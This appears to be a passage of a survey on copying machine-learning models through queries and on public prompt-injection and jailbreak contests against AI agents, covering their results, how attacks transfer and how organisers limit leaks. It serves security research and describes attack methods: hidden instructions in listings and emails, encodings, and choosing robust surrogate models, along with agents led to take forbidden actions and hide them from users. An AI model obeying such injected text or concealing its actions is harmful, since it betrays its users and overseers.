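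Papernot and colleagues also attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google. After 800 queries, Amazon's model misclassified 96.19 per cent of their altered images and Google's misclassified 88.94 per cent. But they had trained all three hosted models themselves, by uploading MNIST to their own accounts, so nobody relied on them. They also allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1, three times the largest limit in the no-box experiments described earlier.

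The starting images need to look something like real inputs. When Papernot and colleagues tried random noise instead, the copies failed to learn. Truong and colleagues got 84 per cent from noise, perhaps because they used far more queries.

### When labels are expensive

Released labels can also replace some of the target's answers. Shafran and colleagues trained copies on the same images with three kinds of label: the target's full probabilities, only its top category, and the correct label from the dataset. The copies were almost equally accurate. So if a contest releases labelled photographs, an attacker who wants an accurate copy gains little by sending them to the target, and would do better to query it with unlabelled ones.

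An experiment on chip design shows how the two sources of labels combine. In *The Dark Side*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict where the wiring of a planned chip would become too crowded. A company that wants to train such a model has plenty of designs but few labels, because it has to run design software to produce them. A single layout of a circuit with more than a million gates can easily take more than a day.

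The researchers divided their data so that the target and the attacker shared no layouts. They measured performance by ROC AUC, as in the bank-transaction contest.

| Model | Training data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 40% of the data, with correct labels | 0.806 |
| Attacker's model without queries | Another 10%, with correct labels | 0.765 |
| Copy | Another 40%, labelled by the target | 0.796 |
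| Copy with extra labels | Both of the attacker's sets | 0.811 |

The small labelled set resembles a contest release. A model trained on it alone was clearly worse than the target, while a copy made with only unlabelled designs and query access nearly matched the target. Adding the labelled set raised the copy's AUC by 0.015, to slightly above the target's.

The lead of 0.005 is too small to mean much without repeated runs. The attacker's data also came from the same pool of 74 circuits as the target's, each with several layouts, so it may have resembled the target's data more closely than a competitor's would. Xie and colleagues did not report how often the copy and the target agreed.

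### Checking the copy

An attacker who copies a model this way doesn't automatically know how good the copy is. The attacker can easily measure how often the copy agrees with the original by sending more queries, but measuring accuracy requires correct labels. If the attacker sets aside 1,000 released photographs and the copy labels 90 per cent of them correctly, the margin of error is about two percentage points. With 100 photographs, it is about six. Photographs used for training can't serve as a fair test, so the attacker has to choose between better training and a more reliable check.

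Orekondy and colleagues couldn't get the owner's test data when they copied a commercial service that describes faces, so they collected the service's answers for about 5,000 images and screened them by hand. On these images, the copies performed 76 to 82 per cent as well as the service, for $30 in queries. The owner's validation data would have saved them the screening and shown how the copies handled the faces that the owner considered important.

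### Why examples alone do not produce a copy

An attacker cannot copy the target from released examples without also having the target's answers. Training on 1,000 labelled photographs gives the attacker a new classifier that follows the company's labelling rules, like the chip model without queries. This classifier may be useful, but it won't reproduce the target's mistakes. For example, if the marketplace's filter wrongly allows folding knives, the validation photographs of them are still labelled "weapon", so a model trained on them learns to reject pictures that the filter would allow.

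The situation would be different if an organiser released the target's outputs along with the examples. The 5.9 million pieces of text that Hartmann and colleagues published with Perspective's scores are effectively queries that someone else has already made. Anyone could train an approximate copy of Perspective on them, even after the service closes.

### Finding out what the target trained on

Released validation data can also help with membership inference, which is deciding whether a particular example was in the training set. For example, a photographer might want to know whether the marketplace trained its filter on their pictures. Models are often more confident about examples they were trained on, so the photographer can compare the filter's confidence on their pictures with its confidence on the validation photographs, which the company kept out of training.

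Suppose the filter returns probabilities, and only ten of the 1,000 released photographs score above 0.998. If the photographer treats every picture that scores above 0.998 as training data, they will be wrong about roughly 1 per cent of unseen pictures. They can't tell from the released photographs how many training pictures would also score that high. If the filter scores training and unseen pictures alike, only about 1 per cent would, and the method would be useless. The method could also mislead if the released photographs differ from the photographer's in some other way, such as being newer.

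### Copying commercial language models

In-domain examples may matter less for language models, because ordinary text is easy to find. Shafran and colleagues copied a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Sentences from Wikipedia, and even random sequences of real words, still worked fairly well as queries when the target gave false answers to unfamiliar inputs. The researchers attribute this to the queries' similarity to the target's own data. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes attacks that copied text classifiers with random or unrelated queries. It also describes a 2024 attack that used specially designed queries to recover some parameters of commercial language models.

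Realistic queries could still help an attacker go unnoticed. *Caliber* (2026) argues that providers can't reliably distinguish an attacker who has an ordinary subscription and knows the model's task from a heavy user, since both send similar questions in similar numbers. According to *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026), each query can look plausible by itself, and the suspicious pattern may appear only over many requests. Real contest examples would probably blend in better than random words, although neither paper tests this.

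The data an attacker should collect also depends on the purpose of the copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) compares several attacks on language models, each with 1,000 queries. One attack trained its copy on complete responses. That copy came closest to the target's wording but did not solve the most tasks. Another attack kept only the answers extracted from the responses. Its copy solved nearly as many tasks as the best one, but its wording was the least like the target's. A contest's answer key might therefore partly substitute for the model's responses if an attacker only needs correct answers, but an attacker who wants to imitate how a commercial model writes would still have to query it.

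## Public contests against commercial language models

Anyone can open an account and query a commercial language model, so a contest adds little access beyond free use and permission to attack. The organisers write test scenarios and rarely release examples from a product. Participants produce the most sensitive data, which are the attacks that worked. These attacks are mostly text, so other people can copy them, reword them and try them on other models.

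Most of the contests deal with prompt injection, which is text placed in a language model's input to make it act against its instructions or its user's wishes. Suppose the marketplace adds an AI agent, a language model that can also take actions such as ordering goods. A customer might persuade the agent to issue a refund that its rules forbid, which is a direct prompt injection. In an indirect prompt injection, a seller might hide an instruction in a listing, and the agent follows it when reading the listing for a customer, who may never notice.

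### The 2025 agent contest

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, held a large public contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 and made about 1.8 million attempted attacks on AI agents. The agents were built on 22 language models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Amazon. Several of these models were not yet on the market.

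The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and something it must not do. In one scenario, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and participants had to obtain another patient's data.

Over 60,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3 per cent, and every model failed in every scenario. Success rates per user session were higher, presumably because a session can include several attempts. Direct injections succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1 per cent.

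The researchers then built a benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, up to five for each combination of model and scenario, and tried it on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models failed in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios. Most failed in nearly all of them within 10 to 100 attacks per scenario.

That last result is partly due to the test's design. The benchmark has about 107 attacks per scenario, so 100 queries use almost all of them, probably including some that had already succeeded against the same model. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini are better evidence because the attacks also worked on them, even though neither model was in the contest.

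### The contest published in March 2026

A later Gray Swan contest covered only indirect injections and added the condition that the agent, as well as taking the harmful action, had to give the user a reply that didn't reveal it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes 41 scenarios in which agents used tools such as email, wrote software or operated a computer screen. The 464 participants attacked 13 models for a share of $40,000.

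Of 271,588 attempts, each a single try at one model in one scenario, 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was 4.82 per cent for tool-use agents, 3.13 per cent for computer-use agents and 2.51 per cent for coding agents.

Even the lowest rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

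1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 39 per cent at a success rate of 0.5 per cent per attempt, and almost 100 per cent at 8.5 per cent. But real attempts are not independent, and some scenarios are much harder than others. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, despite about 12,000 attempts, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. An attacker with one particular goal could therefore do much better or much worse than these figures.

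Participants had an important advantage over real attackers because they saw the whole conversation leading up to the injection, including which tools the agent had used, and knew exactly which action to trigger. A seller who hides an instruction in a listing doesn't know what the customer has asked the agent to do or what the agent's tools are called. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn, though an attacker who can adapt over several turns might do better.

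The organisers also asked companies to switch off any separate filters that normally screen a model's input or output, so the commercial models being tested lacked some of the protection a customer might get.

### What participants learned and kept

Both contests hid the models' names. In the 2026 contest, each participant saw a different random set of aliases, so "Model A" on one person's screen could be "Model B" on another's. This was meant to stop people from favouring or avoiding particular models, but it presumably also made it harder for participants to compare findings.

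Participants didn't learn which company's model they had beaten, but they saw the agent's response to every attempt. They could find out which aliases were easy to beat, what each one refused, and which changes to an attack made a difference. They could also adapt an attack that had worked on one alias for use on another.

Hiding the models' names does little to prevent later use of an attack, because participants wrote the attacks and could save them to try on the public version of each model. Successful attacks in the 2026 contest averaged about 19 per participant, though a small number of skilled people contributed a disproportionate share.

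One person's attacks can be valuable on their own. Dziemian and colleagues found that a single participant had written a group of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

### Transfer from strong models to weak ones

To measure how well attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them against all 13 models and two others. The table shows how attacks from three of the models performed on the other models.

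| Model that the attack first beat | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker models too, but attacks that beat weak models rarely worked on the most robust ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped with the analysis, highlights the same pattern in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Zou and colleagues had also seen it in 2025, and found that models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

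This suggests that an attacker targeting a language model may do better to practise on the most robust surrogate model available, since an attack that succeeds there has a good chance of working on other models. With image models, by contrast, it helps if the surrogate resembles the target.

The evidence has limits. Only 44 of the attacks came from Claude Opus 4.5. Participants could also reuse a successful idea on other models during the contest, so an attack credited to one model may have been developed on another. Dziemian and colleagues warn that this may inflate the transfer rates. Attacks did not always work a second time even on the same model.

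### Singapore's 2026 challenge

Singapore's digital regulator, IMDA, tested whether protections work equally well in different languages. Its *Challenge Report* (2026) describes a three-hour, invitation-only contest in January 2026 for more than 80 specialists from 14 Asia-Pacific countries. Participants tried to extract a secret text from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a language of their own country, such as Khmer or Thai.

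The applications ran on two models, Google's Gemma 3 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION, which is based on Gemma. Participants were not told which model they were attacking. The table shows the share of attempts that extracted the secret.

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Phrasing that conceals the intent | 48.15% | 58.90% |
| Unusual spellings or encodings | 21.59% | 52.54% |
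| Appeals to authority, politeness or local custom | 37.56% | 26.26% |
| Requests disguised as a legitimate task | 46.28% | 47.25% |

IMDA concludes that developers can't rely on safeguards designed for English. The figures for unusual spellings strongly support this, and the figures for concealed intent give it moderate support. But disguised requests worked about equally well in English and other languages, and appeals to authority or custom worked better in English.

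IMDA also reports that extracting a secret with the same question took 58 attempts in English and only one in Khmer. Luck may explain part of the difference. In a Khmer example elsewhere in its report, the application first refused to reveal one secret, then revealed another when asked the same question.

The report prints several successful attacks in full. This probably does little harm, because the applications were simple simulations and the secrets were made up for the contest.

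### Contests in late 2026

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for indirect injections. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, names Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors. New scenarios came out each week until 2 November. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that all models on the public platform have their guardrails on. The company also runs private contests for vetted people. The results do not appear to be public as of early December 2026.

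Fredrikson also said that attacks have become much harder since the platform's first contest, in September 2024, when participants broke some models within minutes and usually broke even the best-protected ones within about a day. Developers have since made their models much more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Fredrikson thinks fewer people are now able and willing to do it. If so, a collection of working attacks is now more useful to someone who couldn't have written them.

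Another contest targeted AgentSense, a security product that monitors AI agents to stop them from following untrusted instructions or doing tasks they were not meant to do. In November 2026, the cloud-security company Cato Networks offered $10,000 to each of the first three people to defeat it, according to 商傳媒's *資安業者懸賞萬美元徵求駭客破解AI防護工具* (2026), a Chinese-language news report.

Cato already supplies AgentSense to customers, and participants knew which product they were attacking, so they would know where else a successful attack might be useful. Cato plans to use every weakness participants find to improve the product, but until it does, a successful participant may know how to get past a defence that companies rely on.

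### Contests that published their attacks

Some organisers have released nearly everything their participants wrote.

| Contest | Targets | What became public | Evidence that the attacks work elsewhere or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | GPT-3, ChatGPT and FlanT5-XXL | More than 600,000 prompts | At least 6,000 prompts worked only some of the time |
| LLMail-Inject, 2024–2025 | GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3 | 208,095 distinct prompts, with the contest software | 22.8 to 58 per cent success on four other models |
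| OpenAI's challenge, 2025 | gpt-oss-20b | Participants' findings and write-ups | One finding also worked on o4-mini, an older model |
| Gray Swan contest, published 2026 | 13 models | 95 attacks on Qwen, with the test software | None of the 95 transferred to a closed model |

*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which more than 2,800 participants tried to make a model output a harmless fixed phrase or reveal a hidden key. The release includes 41,596 prompts submitted for scoring, of which 83.2 per cent worked, and 560,161 trial prompts, of which 7.7 per cent worked. The failed prompts can also be useful because they show what a model resists. *Tensor Trust* (2023), a paper on an online game in which players attacked each other's defences, also released almost all of its attacks and defences.

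Microsoft researchers and others organised LLMail-Inject, a contest to attack a simulated email assistant. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMail-Inject* that 839 people submitted 461,640 attack emails in two phases. In the main tasks, an email had to reach the assistant, get past any detector and make the assistant send a particular message. Fewer than 1 per cent of first-phase submissions did all three. Many attacks looked like ordinary work emails, which makes the collection unusual and harder to filter.

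Anyone could download gpt-oss-20b, the target of OpenAI's challenge. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the model can run on most desktops and laptops with 16 GB of memory. Each team could submit up to five problems and had to upload its findings as datasets with a write-up, according to JOAI's events listing *Red‑Teaming Challenge*. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants.

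Some attacks circulated before the challenge ended. *Quant Fever, Reasoning Blackholes, Schrodinger's Compliance, and More* (2025), a paper based on one of the entries, uses three of them, taken from public posts, as baselines. Durner, a participant, describes another team's attack that imitated the downloadable model's own reasoning and also worked on o4-mini, a commercial model from the same company, OpenAI. This single example suggests that a company that releases a downloadable model may also be letting attackers privately develop attacks that work on its commercial models.

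People at DEF CON, a hacking conference, tested a range of models in 2023. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) includes this exercise among six case studies. In the other five, a company tested its own model or product.

### What the releases revealed about real products

Most contest scenarios are invented, but two of these releases disclosed something closer to a product.

HackAPrompt's organisers based the contest's templates on exact prompts obtained from companies such as Sociable AI, or on similar prompts they reconstructed, and published the templates in full. If a template matches the instructions in a company's product, an attacker can practise with it on the same language model without contacting the company. However, the templates may differ from the original prompts because of the contest's goals and added restrictions, and companies can easily rewrite their prompts.

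One of the defences in LLMail-Inject was Prompt Shield, a commercial Microsoft classifier that detects prompt injections. Microsoft trained it on private data and did not release the classifier itself, but Abdelnabi and colleagues published its output for every submission so that others could check their results.

An attacker could train a copy of the classifier on these outputs, as with the published Perspective scores, then test new emails on the copy in private. Of the contests against language models described here, this one released the data most likely to help someone copy a product. No one appears to have tried this, and a copy would imitate the versions used in the contest, which Microsoft may have since replaced.

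An attacker might not need a copy. When the researchers reran the 25,323 first-phase attacks that had triggered the email tool, the original classifier detected only 60.4 per cent, an updated version detected 67.8 per cent, and a defence that used another language model to judge each email detected 99.4 per cent.

### How soon old attacks stop working

Schulhoff and colleagues warn that their prompts may stop working as companies update their models. None of the studies described here tracks the same attacks on a model month by month, but some compare older and newer models.

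Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed attacks from their contest against four models it had not targeted. The table shows how often each model took the unauthorised action.

| Model | Success of replayed attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B, trained to resist prompt injection | 32% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort | 22.8% |

GPT-4o was available before the contest, so its result is evidence of transfer, not of how attacks age. The other three models came out after the contest. Old attacks succeeded less often on them, but still often enough to be a threat, at least without an additional detector. The models also differ in size, training and amount of reasoning, so release date alone may not explain the differences.

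The attacks used by Dziemian and colleagues succeeded in 45 per cent of tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent of tests on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Part of this drop is expected, because the attacks included some that participants had written against the older model.

Attackers can also use an old collection to create new attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 summarise the techniques in successful attacks and write 500 new prompts from the summary, without feedback or revision. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. They also adapted old attacks to other tasks on GPT-4o. The adapted attacks succeeded 37 per cent of the time against a coding agent, 28 per cent for uploading files and 45 per cent for deleting calendar entries.

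A particular prompt may lose much of its value within one model generation, while the technique behind it lasts longer. None of these tests covers the leading models of late 2026, and the 2 per cent success rate on GPT-5.2 suggests that an attacker might need to try many times or revise the prompt further.

A published attack on a downloadable model could keep working for as long as someone uses an old copy without additional protection. OpenAI can improve its next model, but it can't change copies of gpt-oss-20b that people have already downloaded. Weedon (2025) points out in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals* that OpenAI gave up the ability to enforce safeguards or withdraw access when it released the model.

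### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

Schulhoff and colleagues argue that HackAPrompt's data is more useful for defence than for attack, because many attacks were already available online and the contest's target phrase was harmless. They acknowledge that someone could adapt the techniques to produce harmful output, and that knowing which attacks are common could help attackers avoid detection.

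*Detecting Prompt Injection Attacks Against Application Using Classifiers* (2025) describes a project that used HackAPrompt's trial prompts as data for detectors. The researchers replaced the contest's keyword with random strings, presumably so that a detector wouldn't just learn to spot that word.

Published attacks can also reveal that a defence is much weaker than a company would conclude from older benchmarks. Meta SecAlign failed less than 5 per cent of the time on older benchmarks, many of which use fixed attack templates, but 32 per cent of the time on attacks from LLMail-Inject. GPT-5 failed at most 0.2 per cent of the time on other agent benchmarks, but 22.8 per cent of the time on these attacks.

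The organisers of LLMail-Inject used attacks from the first phase to build a blocklist for the second, and also improved the other defences. In the second phase, no one got past all the defences combined when the target was GPT-4o-mini. Because the organisers changed so much at once, this result doesn't show how much the first-phase attacks helped. The attackers also adapted. The updated classifier detected 67.8 per cent of first-phase attacks but only 48.7 per cent of second-phase attacks.

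A larger collection of attacks does not always produce a better defence. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on attacks from two automated tools. The version trained on 7,132 attacks from one tool failed 19 of 40 difficult tests against the new attacker that was most effective against it, while the version trained on 4,282 attacks from the other tool failed 11. The larger collection led to a weaker defence in three of the four setups the researchers tried.

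The researchers think the tools kept rewording the same few tricks. Contests may produce less repetition because many people take part, and LLMail-Inject's second phase blocked close variants of earlier attacks. But the number of attacks in a release is a poor predictor of how useful the release will be for training or breaking a defence.

Contest findings help defenders only if someone acts on them. OpenAI said every new problem found in its challenge could become a reusable test. Weedon questions how the company decides which findings to act on, and asks for more information on whether they lead to real changes.

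Defenders get much of the benefit of these contests whether or not the attacks are published. An organiser can privately give a company the attacks on its model, and the company can fix the problem without informing attackers. Publication mainly helps people outside these arrangements, such as independent researchers and small firms that build detectors. It helps attackers most when no one will update the target model, or when the attacks beat a robust model, because such attacks are likely to work on many others.

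The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues published had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. This limits the risk to commercial services, but people who run Qwen themselves may still be exposed. It also makes the release less useful for testing the closed models.

No one appears to have measured how often criminals use attacks from contests, or how many attacks a public release has prevented. Defensive uses are easier to see because researchers publish their detectors and test results, so it is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders gain more.

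## How organisers and model owners limit what gets out

Organisers can rarely be sure whether publication will help attackers or defenders more, but they can choose what to release, when and to whom. Each of the usual safeguards prevents one kind of leak but not others. For example, a company can keep all its validation photographs secret while hundreds of participants still learn how to get past its filter.

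### Secret test data and submitted programs

The most reliable way to protect validation data is to keep it secret. Participants can upload programs for the organiser to run on the secret examples, as they did in both NIPS contests.

The organiser has to pay for the computing and run strangers' code safely. Participants struggle to fix a program when they can't see the inputs on which it failed, but detailed error messages would again reveal secret data. A participant could write a program that crashes if the first photograph contains a knife, and so learn one fact about the data from each submission.

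This safeguard protects only the data. If the target is the filter that runs on the marketplace's website, the author of a winning program still has a working attack on the product. Contests against language models can hardly use this safeguard, because participants usually write their attacks by hand and need to read the model's replies.

### Stand-ins and synthetic examples

Stand-ins keep the product and its data out of a contest, but they usually make the contest less realistic. A closer imitation makes the contest more informative but also makes the attacks more dangerous.

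OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) gives an example of how useful a close imitation can be to an attacker. OpenAI trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models, and let it practise on a simulation that closely mirrored an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red then used its attacks on the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

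Organisers can also release synthetic (computer-generated) examples, which contain no customer data but can still reveal how a product works. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check what users send to its model Claude and what Claude answers. Anthropic trained them on artificial conversations, which Claude helped to write from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules allow a recipe for mustard, for instance, but not one for mustard gas. If Anthropic released some of these conversations for a contest, attackers could study this training data to learn which content the rules permit and forbid.

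### Coarse scores and query caps

Rounding scores makes it harder to extract labels, and honest participants lose little. If an attack program succeeds on 400 of 1,000 photographs, the margin of error is about three percentage points, so a decimal place adds almost no information about how good the program is.

Rounding scores works best when combined with a limit on submissions. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 photographs show weapons and a participant gets one score a day, rounded to a whole per cent, for 30 days. There are about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of scores, but about 10¹⁴⁰ ways to choose which 100 photographs show weapons. The participant therefore can't work out all the labels from the scores, whatever they submit. They could still learn some labels, including whether a few borderline knives count as weapons.

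An organiser can also withhold scores until the contest ends, or use the Ladder algorithm, which reports only clear improvements. Both make it harder for participants to tell whether a change helped.

In a public challenge that Anthropic held in February 2025, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count as harmful. Anthropic acknowledges that this feedback made attacks easier to find than in real life, where a criminal would have to follow the model's instructions to see whether they worked.

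Query caps limit what participants can learn about a target model, but they also limit what the organiser can learn from participants. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with attempts throughout their contest, with no sign of levelling off. If that holds elsewhere, a cap that halves the attempts would also roughly halve the successful attacks the organiser collects. Caps fail if one person can open several accounts, or if the same model is available without a cap outside the contest.

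A gentler option is to reward participants for making fewer failed attempts. The *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, run by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA, did not penalise failed attempts but used participants' success rates to break ties.

### New test data each round

Replacing the test data makes leaked examples and memorised answers less useful. Dziemian and colleagues expect any fixed set of attacks to become outdated quickly. They aim to update their benchmark every three months by running more contests with new scenarios and the latest models.

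Each round takes work to prepare, and its results are hard to compare with earlier ones. In the contest published in March 2026, 3.2 per cent of attempts succeeded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists a rate of 2.8 per cent for a contest in November 2026. The two contests used different models and tasks, and one counted attempts by conversation while the other counted them by message, so the lower rate is not evidence that models had become safer.

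An organiser could repeat some secret tasks in every round to make results comparable, but the longer those tasks are in use, the more likely they are to leak. New data also can't stop participants from using techniques they have already learned.

### Terms of use and deletion duties

Rules can cover behaviour that technical measures cannot. The older rules of Gray Swan's contest platform banned people from registering more than once. They also barred participants from sharing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent) until all the prizes had been awarded. GSMA disqualified anyone who tried to find out who owned the model.

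Rules against disclosure are easy to set but depend on people obeying them. A criminal can register, collect working attacks and tell no one. Rules tied to a prize are weaker still, because entrants can give up the money and publish, as Felten's group did in the music industry's 2000 contest.

A contest can also require participants to delete its data afterwards. The marketplace could not check that they had, and unless the rules also covered models, anyone who had trained a surrogate model on the photographs could delete them and keep the model. The marketplace could give each participant a slightly different set of photographs to trace public leaks, but this would not reveal private use. Deletion requirements probably work best with universities and companies, which have contracts and reputations to protect.

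### Vetted participants and confidentiality agreements

Model owners have more control if participants must sign a confidentiality agreement before they see anything. Anthropic and OpenAI require one in programmes that pay outsiders to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many requests. The risks are greater than in the marketplace example because a successful participant gets dangerous information from the model as well as a working attack.

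| | Who can take part | What participants see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public challenge, February 2025 | Anyone | Eight questions about chemical weapons, and the grader's verdicts | Anthropic asked them to follow its disclosure policy |
| Anthropic's bounty, terms as of May 2026 | Accepted applicants | A set of biological questions, and free access to a model with the current safeguards | That the programme exists and that they take part |
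| OpenAI's biology bounty, terms from April 2026 | Invited specialists and accepted applicants | Five biological questions | Nothing about their prompts, the model's answers or their findings |

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Without Anthropic's permission, participants may not disclose the questions, other participants' names, or details of the models and safeguards. They also may not disclose jailbreaks, even after Anthropic has fixed them. Anthropic, however, may publish whatever participants submit.

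The OpenAI terms in the table come from its *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into an ongoing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants must still give their affiliation and experience and sign a confidentiality agreement.

Confidentiality also lets companies show outsiders models and safeguards that they would not show the public. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only programme that offered early access to safeguards not yet in public use. Kahn reports that Gray Swan's private contests sometimes use models without guardrails.

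When organisers restrict participation to people they invite, fewer people look for flaws. In an earlier Anthropic programme, 183 invited participants spent over 3,000 hours on a prototype of the classifiers, and none found a universal jailbreak. The public challenge attracted 339 people, who spent about 3,700 hours. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

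This doesn't prove that open contests find more. The tasks differed. The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the public challenge presumably used a later, less strict version.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the safeguards. If a participant thinks Anthropic's fix for a jailbreak doesn't work, they can tell Anthropic but not other researchers or customers.

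### The tiered release of March 2026

Dziemian and colleagues chose a middle course for the attacks from their contest on indirect prompt injection, giving different groups different amounts of data.

| Recipient | What it got |
|---|---|
| The public | The test environment without the attack texts, and 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model |
| AI companies that were partners in the contest | All the attacks on their own models and on models that anyone can download |
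| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Everything |

The 95 published attacks are about 1 per cent of the 8,648 that succeeded. Other researchers can use the test environment to try their own attacks, or ask Gray Swan to evaluate a model on its full benchmark of 2,679 attacks. Such an evaluation is much like running submitted code on secret data, except that outsiders submit a model and the organiser holds the attacks.

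The arrangement gives each company the data it most needs to fix its models without revealing its competitors' weaknesses. But attacks that beat the most robust models usually work on weaker ones too, so a company that receives only the attacks on its own models and on open ones misses some that would work against its products. A developer that was not a partner may get only the public release, even if its model was in the contest.

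The government institutes could fill this gap because they can see which attacks work across companies. However, CAISI says only that it will use the data to give feedback on future contests and improve its own security measurements. Each additional copy of the full dataset also increases the risk of a leak.

The filter for the public release is also limited, because it shows only that the 95 attacks failed against particular closed models in particular tests. The attacks might still work if someone reworded them or tried them on a model released later.

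For the 2025 agent contest, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* announced a stricter plan to publish the test cases but keep the leaderboard private. The aim was to prevent misuse and stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks. This makes scores more trustworthy, but developers who see only a score can't fix weaknesses as easily. The 2026 release, by contrast, lets companies train on the attacks they receive, so a good result on those attacks would no longer mean much.

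Techniques can become public even when a collection stays private. The 2025 paper describes common methods and prints examples, including a shortened version of a template that needs only the harmful request added. The full template worked in 58 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B.

### The argument over openness

The security company Endgame, which sponsored the 2019 malware contest, wrote in its announcement, now on Elastic's website, that "there is no security by obscurity" and that sharing participants' evasion methods is good for security. It argued that a determined attacker can get around any single defence, so a product needs several layers, and that defenders benefit from knowing in advance what attackers might do. But Endgame took little risk with its own product, because participants attacked open-source detectors.

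Researchers also want attack data to improve their understanding of prompt injection, which *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) argues is poor because most systems are proprietary and companies rarely disclose weaknesses. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the adaptive prompt injection challenge LLMail-Inject* (2025) presents that contest's data as a way for others to test existing defences and build better ones.

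The main objection is that a weakness in a language model is harder to repair than an ordinary software flaw. A programmer can often find the faulty code, correct it and send users an update, but a language model has no single faulty line to correct, and an attacker can phrase the same trick in many ways. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that software flaws are generally easier to find and patch, and that it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

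The same announcement says that researchers at Amazon had got Claude Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic considered the method minor but trained a new classifier that blocks it in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming work, which makes the product somewhat less useful.

OpenAI's results also suggest that repairs reduce a weakness without removing it. A type of attack that imitates a model's own reasoning had success rates reaching 95 per cent or more on GPT-5.1 and below 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who keeps trying could still succeed against the newer model.

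The objection justifies caution about publishing attacks that work on models in use, but not complete secrecy, because an organiser can describe a weakness and publish test tools without releasing the exact prompts. The objection matters less when the target is harmless, such as a secret text made up for a contest.

Anthropic is drafting a proposal with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and it could also help organisers decide what to withhold. It scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many harmful tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find. Publishing a jailbreak makes it easier to find, so the other three criteria indicate how much harm publication could do.

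### Whether automated attackers can replace contests

A company that can generate its own attacks has less reason to invite outsiders to write them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used automated attacks to find weaknesses in its web browser's AI agent. GPT-Red, announced in July 2026, is a more powerful version of this idea.

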